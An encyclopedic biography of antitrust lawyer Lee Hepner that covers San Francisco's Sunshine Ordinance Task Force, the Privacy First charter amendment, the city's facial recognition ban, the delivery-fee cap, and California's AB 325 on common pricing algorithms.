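# Lee Hepner's career in technology policy and antitrust law

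## Hepner's path from litigation to the American Economic Liberties Project

Lee Hepner is a California antitrust lawyer and Senior Legal Counsel at the American Economic Liberties Project (AELP), a US advocacy group that campaigns against concentrated corporate power. He began as a litigator and later worked in San Francisco's city government as an aide to an elected supervisor. His career matters to AI policy because several of the disputes he worked on were, or became, about AI. At City Hall he dealt with an ordinance banning facial recognition by city departments. In Sacramento he has testified on bills about software that sets prices and rents. Much of the law he works with long predates commercial AI products, but his antitrust work concerns the power a few companies hold over markets, now including the market for AI.

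Hepner started out representing plaintiffs in labor and First Amendment cases, according to *Lee Hepner*, his staff page at the American Economic Liberties Project. The page names no firm, client or case. Plaintiffs in labor cases are usually workers or unions suing an employer, and those in First Amendment cases are ordinarily suing a public body, because the amendment restrains governments. Legal Talk Network's *Lee Hepner* and The Capitol Forum's *Lee Hepner* repeat the same few sentences word for word, so the three biographies count as one source, presumably written by Hepner or his employer.

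Hepner's staff biographies don't name his law school or give the year he was admitted to the California bar, and neither fact can be established from the other public documents on his career. Such omissions are common in staff biographies and are no reason to doubt his licence. A newspaper called him "Attorney Lee Hepner" in June 2014, so he had probably qualified by then.

### The Sunshine Ordinance Task Force

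The newspaper had written about him because he was about to join the Sunshine Ordinance Task Force, which hears complaints under San Francisco's open-government law. According to a text in a San Francisco Ethics Commission meeting packet (2016), the law requires every policy body to meet in public. It also requires officials to disclose claims against the city that have not yet become lawsuits and, in some circumstances, preliminary drafts of memoranda. Any person may petition the task force to decide whether a disputed record is public.

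The task force has eleven voting seats. Richard Knee described how they are filled in a 2018 opinion article, *Hands off SF's Sunshine Ordinance*. The local chapter of the Society of Professional Journalists nominates a lawyer and a journalist, and the League of Women Voters nominates a citizen. New America Media, a news organisation that has since closed, nominated a journalist from a minority-owned outlet. The Board of Supervisors, the city's elected legislature, chooses the other seven members.

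A December 2015 case in the minutes of the Sunshine Ordinance Task Force (2015) illustrates the work. An anonymous requester had asked the city's transportation agency for records about changes to a bus route, and the agency had answered late. The members first voted that they had jurisdiction over the complaint, then questioned both sides and heard their arguments and rebuttals. The agency admitted the delay, and all eight members present found a violation. The chair asked the agency to search more widely and provide the results within five working days of the written order.

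Such a finding may have had little force. One regular complainant told the same meeting that nobody faced a penalty for ignoring a records request. But the task force could refer a case to the Ethics Commission, as it did in September 2016 after finding that Supervisor Eric Mar had wilfully failed in his duties under the open-government laws (Sunshine Ordinance Task Force, 2016).

The Sunshine Ordinance Task Force can rule against the supervisors who appoint its members, and by 2014 this had caused a long dispute. Joe Fitzgerald Rodriguez (2014), in *New appointments to Sunshine Ordinance Task Force may help government watchdogs grow*, traced it to 2011, when David Chiu, then president of the Board of Supervisors, introduced amendments to the developer's agreement for Parkmerced, a large housing redevelopment. The task force found that the Board's action broke the Sunshine Ordinance, and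 some supervisors responded that the task force had gone rogue. For more than two years afterward, supervisors delayed appointments and blocked nominees of the journalists' society.

Fitzgerald Rodriguez was writing for the *San Francisco Bay Guardian*, which was hardly neutral, since its founder had nicknamed the Board the "anti-Sunshine Gang". But he also quoted Supervisor Scott Wiener, a persistent critic, who said that the task force had been "highly dysfunctional and ineffective" but that the new candidates he had met made him optimistic.

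The Board's Rules Committee delayed those candidates in May 2014, after Supervisors Katy Tang and Norman Yee asked for a more diverse group. It relented on 5 June, and on 10 June the full Board approved six people by 11 votes to none, with Chiu and Wiener in favour. The motion, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Appointments, Sunshine Ordinance Task Force*, appointed Hepner to seat 7, whose holder must be "experienced in consumer advocacy". He succeeded David Sims, for a term ending on 27 April 2016. It is unclear what consumer advocacy qualified him, since the motion records only the requirement. The Board chose the holder of seat 7 itself, so the dispute over the journalists' nominees affected Hepner mainly because his name was on the same list.

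Hepner was active on the Sunshine Ordinance Task Force from the start. At its 2 July 2014 meeting, he nominated himself for vice chair, then withdrew and voted for Chris Hyland, who won (Sunshine Ordinance Task Force, 2014). He then joined an 8 to 1 majority in finding that the transportation agency had failed to provide its procedures for releasing probationary employees.

The same evening, a man complained to the task force that the Civil Service Commission had heard his appeal in closed session. The appeal involved claims of retaliation and discrimination among law-enforcement officers. A deputy city attorney advised that state law forbade anyone to name the officers at the task force's hearing, and the man agreed not to. All nine members present, including Hepner, nevertheless voted to take the case without restricting testimony. They later postponed their decision so they could do more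 research, and Hepner voted for that too.

Hepner did not side with every complainant. In April 2015 he joined the majority when the Sunshine Ordinance Task Force (2015) voted 6 to 2 against finding a violation in a case that seems to have concerned the public's use of audiovisual equipment at Library Commission meetings. These few votes are not enough to reveal a philosophy of open government, but they show that he had experience applying the law to city agencies case by case.

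His service ended early. He was absent on 7 October 2015, when the Sunshine Ordinance Task Force (2015) still listed him in seat 7, and again on 2 December. By 6 January 2016, the Sunshine Ordinance Task Force (2016) listed the seat as vacant, almost four months before his term was due to end, with no reason given in the minutes.

### Legislative aide to Aaron Peskin

Six months later Hepner was back before the task force, this time answering its questions. The minutes of the Sunshine Ordinance Task Force (2016) for 6 July 2016 identify him as a legislative aide in the office of Supervisor Aaron Peskin. He may have given up his seat to take the job, but no document confirms it.

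A legislative aide works for a supervisor and helps to draft and negotiate laws but has no vote. That day, Hepner presented a proposed change to the city's ethics code on "behested payments", which are payments that an official asks somebody else to make, often to a charity. The amendment would have required members of city commissions to file a report when they solicited charitable contributions of more than $5,000. Hepner explained the proposal and took questions. The item lasted about 45 minutes, and the members postponed it. He presented the proposal again on 7 September, and the members postponed it again without setting a date.

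Much of an aide's work is carrying a supervisor's proposal from one body to the next and finding out what people object to. Aides also answer for the office when something goes wrong. At that September meeting, two of Eric Mar's aides, rather than Mar himself, had to explain the unanswered records request that led to the referral to the Ethics Commission.

An aide's work on a San Francisco ordinance does not make the aide its author, because many other people shape the text. Southwestern Law School's *Paul Zarefsky* (2022), a short biography of a deputy city attorney, describes him as reviewing most legislation drafted by other attorneys before it reaches the Board, so city lawyers do much of the drafting. Departments and outside groups also ask for changes, committees amend the text, and supervisors vote on it before it goes to the mayor.

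The names on a finished ordinance reflect only part of that process. An ordinance on delivery services that the San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2022) passed in July 2022 lists seven supervisors, with Peskin first. It also names the deputy city attorney who approved its form on behalf of City Attorney David Chiu, who had been involved in the Parkmerced dispute. It names no aides, so readers can't tell from it how much of the law, if any, an aide wrote.

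Crediting Hepner therefore requires evidence of what he himself did, and for the later years of this job that evidence is scattered. Knee reported that Hepner spoke in 2018 of helping to craft a provision that ended up in Proposition B, Peskin's privacy measure. Knee was campaigning against the measure and was annoyed with Hepner, so his tone calls for caution, but he had dealt with Hepner directly and had no obvious motive to invent a drafting role for him. In spring 2019, Police Magazine cited Hepner as saying that Peskin's office had worked some of the police department's requests into the facial recognition ordinance. This is good evidence that he spoke for the office on the bill, but weaker evidence of who decided what went into it.

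The 2019 article is also the last dated evidence of Hepner as Peskin's aide, a job he held from July 2016 or earlier until at least spring 2019. It is not established where he worked between then and the autumn of 2022. His AELP biography describes the whole period only as "in and out of government".

### Antitrust law and the American Economic Liberties Project

Antitrust law prohibits monopolisation, agreements that restrain competition, and mergers that lessen competition. In the United States, the first two prohibitions date from the Sherman Act of 1890 and the rule on mergers from the Clayton Act of 1914. States have their own statutes, and California's main one is the Cartwright Act. The federal acts don't prohibit size alone, so a company can legally become dominant because customers prefer its product, but it may be breaking the law if it stays dominant by shutting out rivals. An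 important question is therefore whether a firm has market power, meaning the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing so much business that doing so is unprofitable. The federal government, the states and private plaintiffs can all sue. A court that finds a violation can forbid the conduct, and in some cases it can order a structural remedy, which changes what the company owns, for instance by breaking it up.

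Sarah Miller founded the American Economic Liberties Project (AELP) in February 2020 to push for tougher antitrust enforcement and new antitrust laws. She had been deputy director of the Open Markets Institute, another group critical of monopoly. AELP planned to spend about $3 million in its first year, with money from philanthropies including the Omidyar Network. As a non-profit, it can't enforce the law, so it tries to persuade those who can. In March 2023 Miller left to advise Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law.

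The two publications on Hepner's staff page illustrate the group's methods. One, dated 13 September 2022, is a guide for state lawmakers on strengthening their antitrust laws. The other, from November 2022, is an amicus brief, which an outsider files to try to influence a case. AELP filed it in support of the Justice Department, which was appealing a district court's decision to let U.S. Sugar buy its rival Imperial Sugar. AELP relied on the Clayton Act's "incipiency" standard, under which a court should stop a merger that threatens competition before the harm occurs. It argued that the purchase failed this standard whether the sugar market was defined as regional or national.

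AELP staff also write bills. A former senior counsel says on her website, in *About Katie*, that she drafted model legislation at AELP for legislators to adapt and introduce.

The American Economic Liberties Project lists the guide and the brief under Hepner's name, but it describes the brief as its own work and names no author for the guide. He presumably worked on both, but how much he wrote is unclear, as it was with his work at City Hall.

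The guide is nonetheless the best clue to when he joined AELP. If he contributed to it, he was there by September 2022. He could have started earlier, since the page shows only his "latest publications", and no dated announcement confirms when he started. His promotion to Senior Legal Counsel is just as hard to date. ProMarket's *Lee Hepner*, the author page for a piece on airline regulation that he wrote with William J. McGee, lists him as "Legal Counsel", presumably his title before the promotion.

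His work for the group is better documented from 2023, because legislatures record who testifies. CalMatters' *Lee Hepner*, an entry in the news organisation's database of the California Legislature, lists him as an advocate from 2023 to 2025. It includes seven appearances between 2 April and 15 July 2025, five of them on the two bills about pricing algorithms. The other two were on AB 692, a bill about employment contracts that restrain trade, which involves both antitrust and labor law, the field he started in.

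## Public oversight of technology in San Francisco

Hepner's best-documented work on technology policy dates from his time with Supervisor Peskin. Peskin sponsored a privacy amendment to the city charter in 2018 and a surveillance technology ordinance in 2019. In 2021, he helped lead the campaign for a permanent cap on what delivery apps charge restaurants. Hepner's role is clearest in the charter amendment, and no known report or city document connects him with the delivery cap.

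### Proposition B, the Privacy First Policy

In November 2018 San Franciscans passed Proposition B, which added a "Privacy First Policy" to the city's charter, its equivalent of a constitution. The policy sets out 11 principles for handling personal information, including people's locations and IP addresses. For instance, the city should let people see and correct the data held on them, keep that data only as long as necessary, and look for bias in algorithms that use it.

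The fourth principle, which had the most serious implications for technology companies, calls for informed consent and for "alternative and equal access" to goods and services for anyone who refuses. Peskin told the San Francisco Public Press that people who declined to share their data should still be able to use Facebook or rent a scooter. He contrasted this with California's new privacy law, which let customers opt out of the sale of their data but not its collection.

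The principles covered the city's contractors and permit holders as well as its own departments, but only as guidance. Under the charter they are "not binding or self-executing", so a resident could not sue a scooter company for ignoring them. The Board of Supervisors would first have to turn them into ordinances. The city administrator had to propose an ordinance by 31 May 2019, the only firm deadline, but the Board had no duty to pass it.

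Media Alliance's *Why San Franciscans Should Support Proposition B (Privacy First)* overstated the case when it described the measure as a mandate for binding legislation. KQED's *In S.F. Privacy-Transparency Face Off, Yes on Prop. B Is Leading* reported that opponents called the measure "hollow" because it gave officials little new power over privacy. The opponents were mostly right about the measure's legal effect. Media Alliance's better argument was the political one that a privacy law would need a veto-proof majority on the Board, and a clear public vote would help build it.

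Most of the dispute, though, was over transparency. Ordinarily only voters can amend a law that voters passed, but subsection (i) let the Board amend voter-approved ordinances on privacy, open meetings or public records, as long as an amendment was "not inconsistent with the purpose or intent" of the original. These included the Sunshine Ordinance, which Hepner had helped to enforce as a member of its task force.

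The subsection arose because New America Media's closure had left a vacancy on that task force. The city attorney's office advised that only voters could transfer the organisation's nominating role to another group. Knee wrote that the local journalists' society and an allied group, San Franciscans for Sunshine, tried to persuade Peskin and Hepner to sponsor a ballot measure giving the role to the society. Hepner replied that such a narrow change did not merit the time and city resources. He said he was helping to craft a "more elegant" solution, which was to let the Board amend the ordinance. According to Knee, Hepner did not mention that this power was going into a charter amendment on that November's ballot.

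The activists learned of the measure after a political consultant tipped off two journalists. Matt Drange of the journalists' society told the San Francisco Public Press that his group heard in July, when it was "already on its way to the printer". The chair of the task force said nobody had notified its members either.

Their main objection was that "purpose or intent" is a matter of opinion. David Snyder of the First Amendment Coalition, a former attorney for the task force, called the phrase "squishy" and said that in practice it would mean whatever the Board decided. Knee added that the city attorney, who would judge whether an amendment qualified, also defends officials accused of breaking the transparency laws. He feared that a hostile Board could pack the task force with lenient members.

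Peskin and Hepner replied that the wording allowed the Board only to strengthen the Sunshine Ordinance. "We were trying to do a solid for the sunshine advocates," Hepner said. Media Alliance, which supported the measure, argued that a city attorney trying to undermine the ordinance would be unlikely to include a requirement to respect the voters' intent. But the Board previously had no power to amend the ordinance, even in limited ways.

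The journalists had the stronger argument about the text. An outright repeal would surely have failed the test, but an amendment changing who nominates task force members might well have passed, since Peskin wanted the power for that purpose. A later Board could have used the same opening for worse purposes. None of this suggests bad faith on Hepner's part, and even Snyder doubted that anyone had meant the sentence as a poison pill.

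Hepner's handling of the activists is harder to defend. Peskin's office noted that the text had been public for 60 days, and Knee said both men were mystified by the anger. But Hepner had discussed the problem with these groups in person and could easily have told them where the solution was going. He later acknowledged to them that he should have done more to keep them informed. He and Peskin also promised to work with them to strengthen the ordinance if the measure passed. It passed with 57% of the vote.

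Technology companies mostly stayed out of the campaign. Hepner said Facebook and several others had approached Peskin's office early on but had not opposed the measure, probably because they were waiting to see the legislation that followed.

Hepner had ambitious ideas for that legislation, telling the San Francisco Public Press in early 2019 that the office was "trying to look at data privacy regulation as somewhat of an antitrust tool". The concern was that large companies were buying startups simply to accumulate their data. A city has little say over mergers, but it does issue permits to businesses such as scooter companies. Hepner suggested that if Amazon, Google, Uber or Lyft bought a permit holder, the city should re-examine the permit and ask how the use of personal information would change. This would make a startup whose main asset was its customers' data worth less to a buyer,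 and Hepner described limiting that kind of payoff as a major goal.

Kelsey Finch of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, objected that free services are hard to sustain if users provide no data. Cynthia Cole, a lawyer with technology clients, warned that companies could put their offices in San Mateo or Oakland. The charter amendment invites rules on permits but does not mention acquisitions, and there is no sign that the Board adopted Hepner's idea. Still, the idea is the earliest clear evidence of his interest in the subject that became his full-time work at AELP.

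### The Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance

Peskin introduced his surveillance bill in late January 2019. It did not cite the Privacy First Policy directly, but his office called it "an implementation vehicle" for Proposition B, and Hepner said it would build on the voters' mandate. Several nearby governments already required approval for surveillance equipment. San Francisco's bill went further by banning city departments from using facial recognition.

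The final text, in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019), defines surveillance technology broadly. The definition takes in licence plate readers, gunshot detectors, body cameras and software that forecasts crime. A department needed the Board's approval before it sought money for such a technology, acquired it, or put it to a new use. The process had five steps:

1. The department wrote an impact report on how the technology worked, what it would cost and how it might affect civil liberties.
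2. The city's Committee on Information Technology used the report to draft a policy, which set out the permitted uses, who could see the data and how long the department would keep it.
3. The committee held a public hearing and recommended that the Board adopt, modify or reject the policy.
4. The department published the report and the proposed policy at least 30 days before the Board considered them.
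5. The Board voted on the policy as an ordinance. It was to approve only if the benefits outweighed the costs, the policy protected civil liberties, and the uses would not discriminate.

Afterwards the department had to report on the technology every year, and the city's controller had to audit its use. Departments could keep using equipment they already had until the Board acted on a policy for it. In an emergency that threatened death or serious injury, they could use new technology without approval but had to stop within seven days.

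Departments could not get approval to use facial recognition. The ordinance made it unlawful for them to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or any information obtained from it. A department that received such information by accident did not break the law if it had not asked for the information and it logged the event. The ban did not cover federally regulated facilities at the airport and port. The district attorney and sheriff could also claim an exemption from the ordinance by certifying in writing that they needed a technology for an investigation or prosecution.

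The ordinance did not cover private companies, because it worked through the Board's control of departments' money and purchases. Regulating companies would have required a different law and raised harder questions, as MIT Technology Review's *Why San Francisco's ban on face recognition is only the start of a long fight* explained. Many people already unlocked their phones with their faces, so lawmakers would have had to decide which uses were acceptable, how a shop should notify customers, and whether customers could opt out. A privacy bill in Washington state had failed that year over how strong such restrictions should be. In San Francisco, Supervisor Sandra Lee Fewer had proposed only that shops post signs and notify the city if they used cameras to track customers, but she shelved the proposal in February 2019. Hepner said supervisors might later consider banning facial recognition at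 private events on public land, where the city could attach conditions to a permit.

The police department asked for changes to the bill after consulting other departments, businesses and neighbourhood groups. Hepner said Peskin's office accepted some of them, but Police Magazine's *San Francisco Could Ban Use of Facial Recognition by Law Enforcement* (2019) did not identify which. Local critics wanted police to be able to keep using video from shops and residents without red tape. The final ordinance addressed this complaint by letting departments receive information gathered by private parties, though a regular arrangement to supply it still needed approval. It is unknown whether the police had requested this provision.

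On 14 May 2019 the Board passed the bill by 8 votes to 1. Catherine Stefani, a former prosecutor, cast the only vote against it. *Surveillance Legislation* (2019), a memo from the technology trade group sf.citi to its members, listed Shamann Walton and Hillary Ronen as absent. After amendments and further votes, the Board gave its final approval on 4 June by 10 to 1. Mayor London Breed let the ordinance become law without her signature.

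KQED's *San Francisco Bans Police, Municipal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) reported that Stefani said she worried about "politicizing these decisions". A police representative told the Board that the department would need two to four more employees to comply. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an industry-backed think tank, said that advanced technology helped police find suspects and missing people faster and more cheaply. Joel Engardio of Stop Crime SF, a residents' group, suggested a moratorium instead of a permanent ban, so the city could reconsider as the technology improved.

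Engardio's proposed moratorium makes sense if the problem is accuracy. Studies had found that commercial facial-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and better systems might close that gap. But Matt Cagle of the ACLU of Northern California argued that even a perfectly accurate system would let the city identify everyone at a protest. By that argument, the moratorium would end just as greater accuracy had made the technology more dangerous.

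Peskin made a simpler case for the approval process, saying that it was unclear how many departments used surveillance or for what, and that the public ought to know. A later disclosure by the police supported him. In May 2019 they were still saying that they had stopped testing facial recognition in 2017. But Engadget's *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones* (2019) reported that the department had since confirmed to *Wired* that it began a 90-day test of a mugshot search system in January 2019, the month Peskin introduced his bill. The department cut off access when the trial expired but dismantled the servers only once the ban took effect.

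### How the surveillance law changed

Hepner told *Wired* that the ban had made city-issued iPhones with Face ID illegal, even with the feature switched off. Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban* (2019) quotes the passage, which also shows that he was still in Peskin's office in December 2019.

That month the Board unanimously passed a correction, which appears in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019). Departments could now keep a device with built-in facial recognition if they needed it for other work, had not acquired it for that feature, did not use the feature and could not delete it. The amendment also weakened enforcement slightly. Residents could already sue over a violation after giving the city 30 days' notice, but now they lost their claim if the city fixed it within that time.

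In 2022 the Board of Supervisors voted 7 to 4 to let police watch live footage from private cameras for a 15-month trial, according to 48 Hills, a progressive local news site. Mayor London Breed later put a broader measure, Proposition E, on the ballot, and voters passed it in March 2024.

Before Proposition E, the police could not use a new surveillance technology until the Board of Supervisors approved a policy. Under San Francisco's amended code, they can start using it immediately and have a year to submit a policy. They can then continue unless a majority of the Board passes an ordinance rejecting it, and by then officers will probably have come to rely on the equipment. Proposition E also exempted the police department's public safety cameras from the approval process.

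Peskin himself loosened the rules for all departments in December 2024, long after Hepner had left. His amendment, in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2024), let departments write their own policies, which the technology committee would review at a public hearing. After a first report, departments would report every two years instead of annually, and they no longer had to list costs or say how often they shared data with outsiders. The amendment also tightened some rules, requiring reports to give the date and place of each violation and the committee's staff to publish a list of technologies still awaiting a policy every six months.

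San Francisco's facial recognition ban is still law, and Secure Justice, a privacy group, is suing the city for allegedly violating it. *What happened to SF's privacy culture?*, a 2026 article in 48 Hills, therefore goes too far in concluding that later events made the ban ineffective, but its evidence of weak oversight is more persuasive. A police audit in May 2026 found nearly 300 improper searches of the licence plate database over the previous year. Outside agencies had also searched the data extensively, despite a state law against sharing it with them. The approval process that Hepner had explained to reporters still applies to most departments, but it is weakest for the police, whose surveillance had caused most of the concern in 2019.

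### The cap on delivery fees

Breed first capped delivery apps' commissions by emergency order in April 2020, when restaurants could not serve customers indoors. The cap was 15%, while apps had been charging restaurants as much as 30% of each order. Peskin had been planning his own ordinance, according to Bloomberg Government's *San Francisco Caps Restaurant Delivery Fees at 15%*. In June 2021, he and Supervisor Ahsha Safaí led the Board in making the cap permanent, as SFist's *San Francisco Permanently Caps Delivery App Fees at 15%* (2021) reported. Breed declined to sign the law, saying it went further than the public good required.

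DoorDash and Grubhub sued in July. Their *Complaint* (2021) argued that the cap unconstitutionally interfered with their contracts and that customers would pay more. DoorDash had offered a basic 15% plan since April, but most San Francisco restaurants choosing among its new plans had picked ones at 25% or 30%, which included extra services to boost sales. The city replied that the court should defer to the Board's judgement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case go ahead in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*.

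The court never ruled on whether the cap was constitutional, because the two sides compromised. Peskin introduced an amendment on 28 June 2022, and three days later DoorDash, Grubhub and the City and County of San Francisco filed a joint stipulation to pause the case and eventually dismiss it. The Board passed the amendment unanimously in July. Under the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Police Code* (2022), an app could charge more than 15% from 31 January 2023 if it also offered every covered restaurant a core delivery service for no more than 15%. A restaurant could still pay $6 on the $40 order, or agree to pay $12 in exchange for more marketing. This was close to what DoorDash already sold, so the companies got most of what they wanted, but restaurants gained a legal right to the cheaper option.

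Hepner's name is also missing from accounts of Peskin's other measures on gig platforms. Peskin filed the complaint that led the city to investigate DoorDash's treatment of its workers, and the City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco secures over $5 million settlement for DoorDash workers* credits him without mentioning an aide. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority listed Sunny Angulo as the press contact for a proposed tax on Uber and Lyft rides. Hepner may have worked on any of these without being named. But the last dated evidence of him in Peskin's office is from December 2019, four months before the emergency order, so he may have left before the city had a delivery cap.

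## Pricing algorithms and California antitrust law

Hepner's best-documented work at AELP concerns software that recommends prices to competing firms. In 2025 he appeared in Sacramento on two bills about such software. AB 325, which AELP co-sponsored and which covers every industry, became law, while SB 52, which dealt only with rents, stalled in committee.

### How one vendor can coordinate many prices

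Competitors once had to communicate directly to fix prices, but software can make that unnecessary. A vendor sells the same pricing tool to several firms in a market, and each firm supplies figures it would normally hide from its rivals, such as the rents on its signed leases. The tool combines the figures and recommends a price to each firm. The firms never speak to one another, but each may know that its rivals are getting recommendations from the same tool. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the vendor as the hub and its customers as the spokes. Software that two or more competitors use to recommend or set their prices is called a common pricing algorithm.

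A hypothetical example that ignores costs shows why competitors might want this. Two landlords each rent out 100 apartments at $2,000 a month, and the software recommends that both charge $2,200.

| Illustration: what the landlords do | Flats let | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at $2,000 | 100 each | $200,000 each |
| Both charge $2,200 | 95 each | $209,000 each |
| Only one charges $2,200 | 80 for that landlord | $176,000 for that landlord |

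If two landlords compete and only one raises the rent, that landlord loses $24,000 a month. If both raise it, each gains $9,000 a month, while ten flats fall empty and the other 190 households each pay $200 more. Raising the rent is profitable only if the rival does too, and a landlord who is really competing can't count on that. Using the same pricing software can make each landlord more confident that the other will raise the rent, especially if the vendor makes its recommendations hard to refuse.

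The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025) quotes a test for pricing algorithms that Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, suggested in 2017: replace the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob isn't allowed to collect confidential pricing plans from everyone in a market and tell them all what to charge, software probably isn't either.

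The best-known case of this kind is against RealPage, whose software many of the largest American property managers use. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025) describes the case. RealPage collects private lease and occupancy data from the managers and recommends rents to them. After ProPublica investigated the company in 2022, tenants brought class actions, and the Justice Department later sued together with California and eight other states. Their complaint quotes a RealPage executive who saw a "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in landlords competing. The case was still pending when Hepner testified.

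### Why an agreement is hard to prove

Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but they may charge the same price. A landlord who sees a rival's advertisement and matches the rent has done nothing illegal. Even exchanging price information is lawful unless it is part of an agreement. The two rents of $2,200 in the example therefore prove very little. A plaintiff has to show that the landlords were acting together, and there may be no message or contract to prove it.

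Hepner made this the centre of his testimony on 8 April 2025, which appears in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025). The paradox, he said, is that "no one agrees to do something illegal in public". He cited a 1993 California appeal decision, *Cellular Plus*, in which the court recognised that conspirators rarely document what they are doing. Courts therefore infer agreements from circumstances, and Hepner gave examples:

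- Competitors give sensitive, nonpublic information to a third party, which would be against the interest of a firm acting alone.
- Competitors know that their rivals are following the same recommendations and understand that this benefits them all.
- A distributor promotes its product as able to automate pricing decisions.

He also mentioned a case filed the week before against more than 40 construction equipment rental firms. The plaintiffs alleged a conspiracy dating back to 2011. If they are right, it went almost 15 years without a challenge.

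Federal procedure makes the problem worse. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint about parallel conduct must also contain facts suggesting an earlier agreement. Plaintiffs usually can't get a defendant's emails and contracts until a judge lets the complaint proceed, so they may need evidence of the agreement before they can see the documents that could prove it.

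In 2024, federal judges dismissed two complaints in which guests accused hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City of fixing room rates through software from a company called Cendyn. The Las Vegas judge noted that the software relied on public information and that the hotels had not agreed to follow its recommendations. The Atlantic City judge added that the hotels had started using the software at different times. The Justice Department argued that joint use of an algorithm could amount to an agreement even if each hotel made the final decision on its own prices. Hepner's inferences are sensible, but they are much weaker when a tool uses no confidential data and its customers can ignore its recommendations.

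### How AB 325 changed

Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, the Assembly's majority leader, wrote AB 325. AELP sponsored it with Economic Security California Action and TechEquity Action. In the California legislature, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps write it, but it isn't clear from the hearings which words, if any, Hepner wrote.

The version he defended in April was far tougher than the final law. It would have banned any pricing algorithm trained on nonpublic competitor data, according to the successive texts and analyses in CalMatters' *AB 325* (2025). Even if a tool used no such data, a firm could have broken the law by using it when another firm in the same or a related market also did. The firm would have avoided liability only by proving with "clear and convincing evidence" that it neither knew nor could reasonably have known about the other user.

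Hepner told the committee that the bill prohibited the specific kinds of conduct from which courts already infer an agreement. Conduct that is now circumstantial evidence of a conspiracy would have become an offence in itself. This would have removed the need to prove an agreement, but the bill would also have applied to firms that had never conspired.

Aguiar-Curry gave up that approach in stages. On 24 April she removed the separate ban on nonpublic data and the burden on defendants. A firm could still break the law by using a tool it knew, or should have known, a competitor used. By 19 June a violation required a price-fixing scheme or coercion. She also dropped a provision that would have made each violator liable for all the harm the group had caused.

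In April, Hepner had mostly described companies conspiring through software. When he testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 1 July, he also described the software's owner pressuring companies. He told the committee that a fair economy depends on "independent centers of decision making", a phrase from Supreme Court antitrust decisions. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025), he called AB 325 "fundamentally a pro business bill" because it protected a firm's freedom to set its own prices.

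The Assembly passed the bill 54 to 17 on 2 June and approved the Senate's changes on 12 September. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 6 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

### What the law forbids and what a plaintiff must plead

The final text, in the California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025), adds two prohibitions to the Cartwright Act. A person may not:

1. use or distribute a common pricing algorithm as part of a contract, combination or conspiracy to restrain trade; or
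2. use or distribute one while coercing somebody else to adopt a price or commercial term that it recommends for the same or similar products.

Commercial terms include output and availability, so the law could apply to a tool that recommends that landlords keep flats empty. Vendors and their business customers can both be liable, but consumers cannot.

The second part of the law changes what a plaintiff must plead in any Cartwright Act case, whether or not it involves software. The complaint must contain facts that make a contract, combination or conspiracy plausible, but not facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". A tenant suing the two landlords might allege that both gave the vendor confidential data, that each knew the other was doing so, and that both then followed its recommendations. At that stage, the tenant would not have to rule out that each landlord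 had chosen $2,200 on its own.

This makes it easier to start a case, but to win, the tenant must still prove the conspiracy and the harm it caused. No California court had applied the *Twombly* rule to a Cartwright Act claim in a published decision, according to the Assembly committees' staff, but the federal appeals court for the western states had. Federal courts normally follow their own rules on pleading, so the new provision will probably matter most in state courts.

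The pleading rule is likely to be the most important part of AB 325. Attorney General Rob Bonta supported the bill while acknowledging that price-fixing by algorithm was already illegal. *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* (Mondaq, 2025) observes that the law requires a conspiracy or coercion, so it might reach little that the Cartwright Act did not already cover. That seems right about the first prohibition, which restates the old law for a new tool. The second may cover more, depending on how courts read "coerces", which the law doesn't define.

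Hepner was more enthusiastic, calling the law "a huge step forward" against "market-rigging tech" in the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Applauds California's New Statewide Ban on Algorithmic Price Fixing* (2025). More Perfect Union, a media group that worked with AELP on the issue, described it as the first statewide law of its kind and the end of a two-year campaign. The law was much narrower than the one Hepner had asked for in April.

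### The opponents' case

The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, and its lawyer, Eric Enson, debated Hepner's side at both Judiciary Committee hearings. Enson first argued that a new law was unnecessary because collusion is already illegal however companies carry it out. The bill's supporters agreed that it was illegal, but answered that a ban does little good if plaintiffs can't get far enough in court to prove a violation. This supports the pleading rule, but it doesn't explain why the state needed the first prohibition.

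Enson also argued that pricing algorithms are useful and often lower prices. Companies use them to respond to changes in demand, and small firms may depend on them more because they have less data of their own. In a July letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry) Cartwright Act* (2025), opponents warned that the bill would discourage firms from using the technology and impose significant costs.

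Senator Roger Niello asked why the bill seemed to assume that firms study their rivals' prices in order to charge more. Doha Mekki, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division who testified alongside Hepner, replied that in the evidence she had examined, algorithms tended to raise prices or restrict supply. She added that antitrust law has long barred competitors from agreeing even on lower prices, because it protects their independence as well as their customers.

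Neither reply shows that most pricing software is harmful, and the final law doesn't depend on that. The law allows a shop to use its own program to undercut a competitor. It also allows a shop to buy a shared tool, provided that the shop neither conspires nor coerces. Opponents had more reason to worry in April, when sharing a tool could have been enough to break the law. Some cautious firms may still avoid shared tools, since a successful plaintiff can recover triple damages and knowing violations are crimes. A companion law, SB 763, increased the criminal penalties and added civil ones, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*.

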